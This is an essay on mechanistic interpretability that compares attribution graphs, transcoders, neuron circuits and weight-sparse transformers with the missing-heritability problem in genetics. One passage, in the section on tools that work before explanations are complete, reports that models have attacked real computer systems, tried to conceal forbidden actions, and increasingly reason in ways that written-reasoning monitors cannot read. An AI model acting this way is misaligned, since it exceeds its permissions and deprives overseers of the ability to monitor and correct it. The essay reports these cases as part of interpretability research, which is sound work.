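In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it completed it with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have linked Dallas to Texas and then Texas to its capital.

The attribution graph contained both a shortcut and a two-step route. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital city. The Texas and capital-naming features then activated features that favour "Austin". The researchers grouped the features by hand before testing the groups.

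The researchers tested the route in the original model by pushing one group of features at a time below zero. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model continue with words that are not capitals.

Lindsey and colleagues ran a more demanding test by swapping one state for another. They found the features for California by asking the same question about Oakland, then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". Random damage could stop the model from answering "Austin", but it would be very unlikely to produce the capital of the inserted state. Some swaps with places other than US states also worked but needed a stronger intervention.

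As in the haemoglobin model, grouping makes the result understandable, but the diagram is a heavy simplification of the graph behind it.

### How much a graph explains

A full attribution graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and arrows that influence the answer least. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%. They published graphs of four sizes for one prompt that asked for an acronym. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph.

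| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A stricter score counts only influence that researchers can trace back to the prompt's tokens. It is lower than the completeness score because new errors enter at every step. If 80% of each node's input came from features or tokens, 64% of the influence would be traceable after two steps and 51% after three. One published graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 on the stricter measure.

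Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The published examples, including the one about Dallas, are successes, so readers can't infer much from them about how well the method works on a typical prompt.

The error nodes contain only part of what the graph leaves unexplained. When Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Other gaps are not marked in the graph. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks text following that letter. It did not explain how the model had picked out 1945, because that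 happened in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed.

The gaps also make negative results hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyming word before starting the line that ends with that word. They found features for these planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

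A graph can match the model's output but show the wrong mechanism, since the transcoder is trained to match the MLPs' outputs and may do so in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The arrows between neighbouring steps are therefore more trustworthy than predictions about distant effects.

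Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

### A remainder with a known total

Geneticists had to estimate the total they were trying to explain. For height, the size of the gap depends partly on which estimate they choose, and some of it could be an artefact of relatives sharing a home. Neural network researchers can run the model, record every MLP output and subtract what the features supply, so they know each error term exactly.

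Circuit tracing has no agreed scale for what it leaves unexplained, whereas heritability research measures both the explained and unexplained parts as shares of variance. Depending on the measure, the unexplained part is 22% of the MLPs' output in Haiku, half of the harder next-token predictions in the small model, or three quarters of the prompts. These figures can't be converted into one another. The size of an error may also be a poor guide to its effect on the answer, which depends on where the error falls.

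The size of an error term does not show what causes it. Similarly, the 2010 estimate for height gave the combined contribution of common variants before geneticists could identify most of them. Geneticists later found many of these variants by using larger samples. Whether larger transcoders will help identify the causes of the errors depends on what the errors consist of.

### What a small rise in loss can hide

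Researchers often judge a set of features by substituting its output for a layer's output and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. They may report this as "loss recovered", where 0% means the model does as badly as it would with the layer's output deleted, and 100% means it does as well as the intact model.

This scale can make a poor substitute look good. Suppose the loss is 2 in the intact model, 12 with the output deleted and 2.5 with the features inserted. The features recover 9.5 of the 10 points, or 95%, but the last half point is the hardest to gain. If loss falls with size at the rate measured for the Pythia models, a model with a loss of 2.5 would be about one-fifteenth the size of a model with a loss of 2.

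The quanta model of language learning shows how many skills could be missing despite such a figure. Suppose a model has learned a billion skills, or quanta, and the exponent is 0.083, as in Pythia. If it kept only the 100 million most useful, it would still have about 96% of its original improvement in loss over a model that has learned nothing, because each of the lost skills mattered only for rare tokens.

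The problem also appears in real measurements. OpenAI trained a set of 16 million features on GPT-4, and when their output was inserted into the model, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Such comparisons require a reliable scaling curve, which is hard to obtain, and the count of lost skills also depends on the quanta model being right. Features that reproduce the model poorly can still be useful for particular purposes. But a high percentage of loss recovered is weak evidence that a set of features is nearly complete.

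The gap in genetics was obvious because the undetected variants for height jointly accounted for most of its heritability. In a language model, a very large number of missing features might barely change the average loss, so this gap could be harder to notice.

### Missing features or the wrong units

If the errors come from a long tail of rare or weak features, larger transcoders should gradually capture them, as larger GWAS found more variants. Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the error to transcoders that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. Adding features reduced the error, though with diminishing returns.

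Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for structure in the errors of sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a model's activations from features much as a transcoder reconstructs MLP outputs. They could predict about half of the error with a linear function of the activations. Missing features could produce this half. If a concept corresponds to one direction in the activations and the autoencoder has no feature for it, the error is the part of the activations along that direction, which is a linear function of the activations.

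The other half seemed to contain fewer features that the autoencoder had yet to learn, and new autoencoders trained on it performed worse. Larger autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same passages of text as smaller ones. A long tail of missing features therefore probably explains part of the remainder, but adding more features of the same kind may not remove the rest.

The features a transcoder finds can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because each feature that favours "during" covered only some of the contexts. The features became narrower as the transcoder grew. Larger transcoders thus capture more of the computation but split general concepts into more pieces, which researchers have to regroup by hand.

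There may be no single set of units that suits a whole network. For example, a model might represent 1,000 foods by 50 attributes, such as colour, price and sweetness. One circuit recalls recipes and depends on which food it is, while another deals with stains and depends only on the colour. If researchers use foods as their units, colour becomes a sum of up to 1,000 small contributions. If they use attributes, each food in the recipe circuit becomes a combination of 50 attributes. They cannot simply add the two descriptions together, because each already accounts for the whole activation.

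In that case, the long tail of weak causes would result from the choice of units, and different units would replace it with one strong cause. The haemoglobin study benefited from such a change when it replaced thousands of separate gene effects with a few programs.

### Circuits in the original neurons

Another option is to use the neurons themselves, which reproduce the model exactly and so need no error terms. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits made of neurons have to be larger than circuits made of features. They studied how Llama 3.1-8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, such as "is" and "are" after "The parents". They measured the difference between the two verbs' logits.

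They estimated how much each neuron contributed, kept the largest contributors, and set all the other neurons to their average activations. On their faithfulness scale, the whole model scores 100% and a model with every neuron set to its average scores 0%.

About 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in the model's 32 layers gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Removing only those 200 almost eliminated the model's preference for the right verb. This second test checks whether backup components could do the same job without the circuit.

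Earlier researchers had concluded that neurons made poor units partly because they measured the output of the MLP, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Circuits built from those outputs needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from the neurons' own activations. When Arora and colleagues used the activations and a better way of estimating contributions, neurons did as well as features from sparse autoencoders. They did not run the same comparison with Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders. They point out that Ameisen and colleagues had compared those transcoders with neurons only after setting the neurons' weak activations to zero.

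The connections between neurons were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. A person may therefore be able to read through a list of 200 neurons but not a description of how they work together.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment on a version of Llama 3.1-8B trained to follow instructions. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, and changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. A different model and different units led to a similar account, which is reassuring. But the researchers knew which groups to look for when they picked the 23 neurons, and the diagram leaves out the other 234.

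The descriptions of single neurons are also imprecise. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one that promotes "Austin" does so because it promotes words ending in "un". Like the arithmetic rules in Llama 3, such neurons give a precise answer only in combination. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

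In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and argues that superposition was largely a misreading. He helped to find the 2019 example that introduced the idea, in which an image network seemed to store information about cars in neurons for dogs. He now argues that no later neuron recovers the car from that combination. He thinks that most neurons that appear to have several functions started with one and extended it. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

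Neurons in many recent models can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and Cammarata counts the two directions separately. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of these directions have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the count includes.

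*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites another Goodfire result, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by 2.9%. At the rate measured for Pythia, making a model about 29% smaller would raise the loss by the same amount. This comparison is rough because Goodfire studied a different kind of model, but the weak activations could together contribute substantially to performance.

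Even without a long tail of rare concepts, readable units would not guarantee a complete explanation. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that the researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 parameters and did not succeed. A network that small has no room for thousands of rare concepts, and anyone can print out all of its weights, so the difficulty must lie in how its parts work together. Llama 3.1-8B has almost 20 million times as many parameters.

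### Tools that work before the explanation is complete

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that it has proved difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. The team now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing what models do at different levels of detail.

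Lindsey also explains why the team needs results sooner. Developers have been able to catch many problems by reading what a model writes while it reasons, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know why the model acted as it did, and they can sometimes learn this without tracing every step of the computation.

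A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems.

Instead of tracing circuits, researchers can translate a model's activations directly into sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool for this, citing as one motivation that the output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs is itself complex and needs interpretation. According to Lindsey, translating activations into text is proving easier than fully explaining a model's mechanisms, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

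## Whether genomes and networks set the same limit on explanation

Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, and geneticists still do not know what most of the variants for height do. One possible reason is that both fields have reached the same barrier. The argument for such a shared ceiling has three steps:

1. The outcome is the sum of a very large number of small contributions.
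2. A person can follow only a few of those contributions.
3. For all the others, therefore, only a statistical description is available.

If the argument is sound, better data and tools will improve predictions of human height and network outputs but won't make either much easier to understand.

### Many contributions and limited attention

Height can be described as a sum of many small contributions, but this description fits neural networks less consistently. Llama 3.1-8B can choose between singular and plural verbs nearly as well with only about 200 neurons, a small number by genetic standards. In one image classifier, an additive score over the filters left about 45% of the variance unexplained, probably because the filters interact. For the polygenic tokens in ordinary text, nobody has identified the contributions, so we don't know how many there are.

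A person can follow only a limited number of separate contributions, but this limit is a serious obstacle only when the contributions share no pattern that researchers could use to group them. Thousands of neurons contribute to addition in GPT-J, but positions on a line and a few circles describe much of what they do. In the haemoglobin study, 60 programs summarised the activity of thousands of genes. In both cases, researchers learned something about how the outcome arises without following each part individually.

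The last step is wrong to treat statistics as the opposite of explanation, because a statistical account can explain an outcome. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas by averaging over its molecules without tracking each one. This works because the molecules are alike, so it doesn't matter which of them hit the wall. Variants and neurons are not interchangeable in this way. A polygenic score adds up the effects of variants that act in different tissues and by different routes, so the total reveals little about any one route and does not explain a trait the way the average explains pressure.

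### Lessons from the omnigenic model

Writers who have compared the two fields, or used the omnigenic model as a metaphor, have reached very different conclusions. In *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life*, a 2018 essay on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander takes the model as a lesson for any science that makes slow progress. He recalls that the leader of the Human Genome Project once expected about twelve genes for diabetes and thought researchers would find them all within two years. In his view, genetics recovered when researchers stopped looking for a shortcut and measured everything, which was possible because the genome is a finite list of three billion positions, each with one of four letters. He suggests that other fields should also look for the best combination of many causes and learn to manage complexity they cannot eliminate.

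Neural network researchers can read every weight, so they already have their complete list, and more measurement of this kind cannot solve their problem. Alexander also separates prediction from understanding. He imagines a Martian anthropologist who can predict people's wealth from their occupation and education but does not realise that being wealthy means having a lot of money. An additive score for a network's output could likewise let researchers predict the output without understanding it.

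In *From genotypes to organisms*, Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues (2020) distinguished the generative properties of a genome, meaning how it produces an organism, from its variational properties, meaning how changes in the genome change the organism. They observed that engineers had built very capable neural networks with little idea of how the weights produced the behaviour. The engineers did understand training, which depends on how small changes in the weights change the network's error. Manrubia and colleagues inferred that biologists might likewise understand how organisms respond to genetic change by studying evolution, without first working out what thousands of components do.

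One example from Manrubia and colleagues is sexual reproduction, which breaks up combinations of genes in every generation. Selection should therefore favour alleles that work well alongside many others, making the effects of genes more separable. Other processes favour genes that each affect many traits, and Manrubia and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a full theory. Their approach is an alternative to tracing every part, but it answers general questions. A theory of training might explain why networks learn common skills before rare ones, but not why a particular model gave a particular answer.

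Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, were much more optimistic about tracing the parts. They argue that natural selection doesn't favor structures that people can understand any more than network training does, yet biologists have made sense of many of them. Organisms have limited energy and space and must build everything from the same few kinds of molecule, so the same patterns recur across organisms. Networks also have constraints, such as a fixed number of parameters, and should have recurring patterns too. Gurnee and colleagues believe that researchers can fully interpret networks if they put in effort comparable to what biology has required.

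Biologists understand living things well enough to treat diseases and engineer cells, but they have not explained any complex organism completely. Even for urate levels, after decades of work on the kidneys, the known pathways account for at most a third of the SNP-based heritability.

### What full access changes

Gurnee and colleagues also point out that experiments on networks are much easier. To study the effect of one letter of DNA, geneticists have to compare people who also differ at millions of other places and grew up in different homes, because they cannot rerun a person's life with only that letter changed. A network researcher can run the same input with a component intact and then ablated, measure the difference exactly, and repeat this on any number of inputs. Perturb-seq brings genetics closer to this, but in cultured cells rather than in people.

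Interventions also help with correlated activations, which cause the same problem in networks as linkage disequilibrium does in genetics. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in a language model that seemed to detect ice hockey players, but its average response to each token made it look more like a neuron for Canada. Researchers can test which of the two it responds to by writing one sentence about a Swedish hockey player and another about a Canadian novelist, whereas geneticists cannot separate two perfectly linked variants by collecting a larger sample.

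Even an exact measurement of the effect of ablating a neuron can reveal little about the neuron's role. Gurnee and colleagues ablated single neurons that seemed to represent facts about people, such as their occupation, and the model's answers hardly changed. The model may have worked out the facts before those neurons became active, or other neurons may have made up for the loss.

### The units of a genome

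Alexander's account of why genetics recovered depends on the genome having natural units. Everyone agrees where one DNA letter ends and the next begins. Neurons and weights are equally distinct, but researchers disagree about whether they are the right units for an explanation. Some prefer features spread over many neurons, while Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of individual neurons can be as small as circuits made of such features.

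The contrast with genetics is smaller than it looks, because DNA letters are natural units for recording how genomes differ but not necessarily for explaining how they work. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) reverse the analogy and compare the genome to a variational autoencoder. This kind of neural network compresses an input, such as a picture of a horse, into a short list of numbers and then expands the list into a picture again. Slightly different numbers produce a picture of a new horse. In their analogy, evolution has compressed the form of a species into its DNA, and development expands it into a new individual.

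The numbers in the compressed list often do not correspond to separate parts of the picture, such as the legs or the tail. Mitchell and Cheney think that DNA also encodes the body in this indirect, distributed way, which would explain why so many variants affect most traits. For example, a regulatory stretch of DNA has an effect only when certain molecules bind to it, and other pieces of DNA encode those molecules. The unit that matters is then a relationship between distant places in the genome. They list as an open problem which physical elements and relationships make up the compressed description.

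They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because an autoencoder's decoder, the half that expands the list, is complete before anyone uses it, whereas an embryo has to build the cells that interpret its DNA as it grows. But if they are right about distributed encoding, geneticists agree on the unit of variation but not on the unit of mechanism, much as researchers can list every weight in a neural network without agreeing on which units explain how it works.

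### Networks with few connections

Geneticists can't redesign the human genome to make it easier to understand, but network researchers can train a new network that is. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

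They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they held everything outside it at its average activation. On average, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code about equally well.

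The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and nine connections, and it works as follows:

1. A detector neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark.
2. A classifier neuron becomes positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single.
3. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the classifier's value, which favours the matching mark.

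Such an explanation can also predict a model's mistakes. In another circuit, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, then closes the list with two brackets if the average is above a threshold and one if it is below. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, the same as one among 20. The model should therefore close a long nested list with only one bracket, and Gao and colleagues found that it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

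Each of these circuits took a researcher about a day to explain, and Gao and colleagues had picked tasks whose circuits looked simple. They could only partly explain a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have individual explanations, far more than in dense models.

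Making a model readable makes it much less capable. For a model of a given size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improved both, but Gao and colleagues have found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Better training methods could reduce the extra computation, but Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones. Gurnee and colleagues made a similar prediction in 2023, because they thought that superposition was important to the success of language models and that networks designed without it would either still contain it in a hidden form or be uncompetitive.

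Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect, and they describe both results as preliminary.

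### Small circuits that mislead

A circuit can be small and readable but still misrepresent the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and again found that the sparse ones usually had smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit that performs the nonsensical task of predicting "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. The search found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing between "she" and "he". The model had no reason to learn the nonsensical rule, so the search probably assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

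Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first name. The two names had opposite genders in every sentence Drori used for the search, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the pronoun that does not match the second. No number of such sentences could separate these two rules, which were like a pair of perfectly linked variants. Many searches returned a circuit that followed the wrong rule, based on the second name, and failed on sentences in which both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those sentences right.

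Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. The experiments also ablated nodes by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used average activations, which may give larger but more faithful circuits. Still, the results show that even with full access to a network, researchers can choose the wrong explanation if they test it on too narrow a set of inputs.

### The problem of length

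Full access to a network removes the problem of measurement, but a description of the network might still be too long for anyone to understand, even if it is faithful and uses readable units.

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 forum post, proposes heuristics rather than features as the proper unit of interpretability, because a heuristic describes what a part of the network does and not only what it represents. The post's guess is that a model combines between 1,000 and a million heuristics to predict each token. A person who spent a minute on each could read 1,000 in about 17 hours, but a million would take about eight years of full-time work. That would explain only a single output, which is the least ambitious of the post's three goals. The other two are to explain how a model handles a whole task and to list every heuristic in the model and how they combine.

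A commenter on the post objects that understanding the parts does not guarantee understanding the whole, just as someone can understand a logic gate without understanding a computer built from them. The author replies that language models could do much of the interpreting, and that people would probably not need to understand so many heuristics at once.

The computer example can support either side. Engineers understand computers because they can describe them in terms of adders, memory and instructions without mentioning individual gates. But people designed computers with those levels of description. A trained network may have no such levels, or it may have some that nobody has found. Having few parts does not guarantee an explanation either, since researchers at the Alignment Research Center could not explain a network with only 432 parameters.

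Gao and colleagues expect that even if their method continues to work on more capable models, it would produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour. They also accept that such models may perform complex tasks "in ways that fundamentally defy simple description". The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Gao's announcement of the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, asked how the method could scale to the circuits behind a model's high-level goals and principles. He noted that those circuits presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

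### A true ceiling or the wrong units

A limit on explanation is real if every faithful description is too long, whatever units it uses. If different units allow a short description, the apparent limit came from the choice of units. For example, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, studied small networks that compute logical formulas and found that each feature has a code. A code is a set of neurons that all carry out the same calculation, and different codes can share neurons.

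Suppose neurons A and B together detect when inputs 1 and 2 are both present, and neurons B and C together detect when inputs 3 and 4 are both present. Each neuron counts how many of its inputs are present, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with zero.

| Inputs present | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

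Neuron B is active in all three cases and seems to have no clear function. But A and B are active together only when inputs 1 and 2 are both present, so the code they form has a simple meaning. By looking for such codes in the weights, Adler and colleagues completely explained several small networks, most of them with a single hidden layer. They also found that accuracy breaks down when a formula needs more codes than the network can hold. Nobody knows whether large language models work this way.

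Finding one short description shows that the earlier units were a poor choice, but failing to find one proves much less, because no general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary object. Some information has no short description in any units. If a network has memorised a million random ten-digit phone numbers, a complete account of its contents needs about 33 million bits, though an account of how it looks up a number could still be brief. The same may be true of height. Mutation and chance largely determine which variants exist and how common they are, so there may be no shorter way to state the list of 12,111 variants, but the ways those variants affect a growing bone could be far fewer.

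To find out whether a network's apparent complexity comes from the choice of units, researchers could describe the same network in several kinds of units and compare the lengths of the descriptions at equal accuracy. Gao and colleagues found a 16-fold difference, but they compared two different networks, and the sparse one may have learned a simpler method. Bridges between the sparse and dense models could provide a better test if circuits from the sparse model correctly predicted how the dense one behaves on new inputs.

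Any such comparison needs safeguards against descriptions that are short but false. Researchers can run the same search on a nonsensical task, as Drori did, and see whether it also finds a small circuit. A reader of Drori's post suggested also letting an adversary choose which parts outside the circuit to ablate, to make the result as bad as possible. If researchers always ablate all of those parts at once, errors can cancel out and make a wrong circuit look right.

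Researchers also need to decide in advance what counts as a readable unit. The bag-of-heuristics post acknowledges that heuristics can describe any network if there is no limit on their number. To make the idea testable, one commenter proposed limits, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others in earlier layers and influence fewer than five in later ones. Single neurons in Llama 3.1-8B would fail this test, since Arora and colleagues needed about 100 connections per neuron to preserve most of the model's performance on verbs. The quotation-mark circuit, with nine connections among 12 nodes, would easily pass.

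The more important question is how quickly descriptions grow as tasks become harder. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, including those the task does not use, and Gao and colleagues think they could have understood it without examples of the task. The main parts of the nested-list circuit have 283, and they doubt they could have traced it in the same way. The two circuits come from different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even the harder task, counting brackets, is very simple for a language model.
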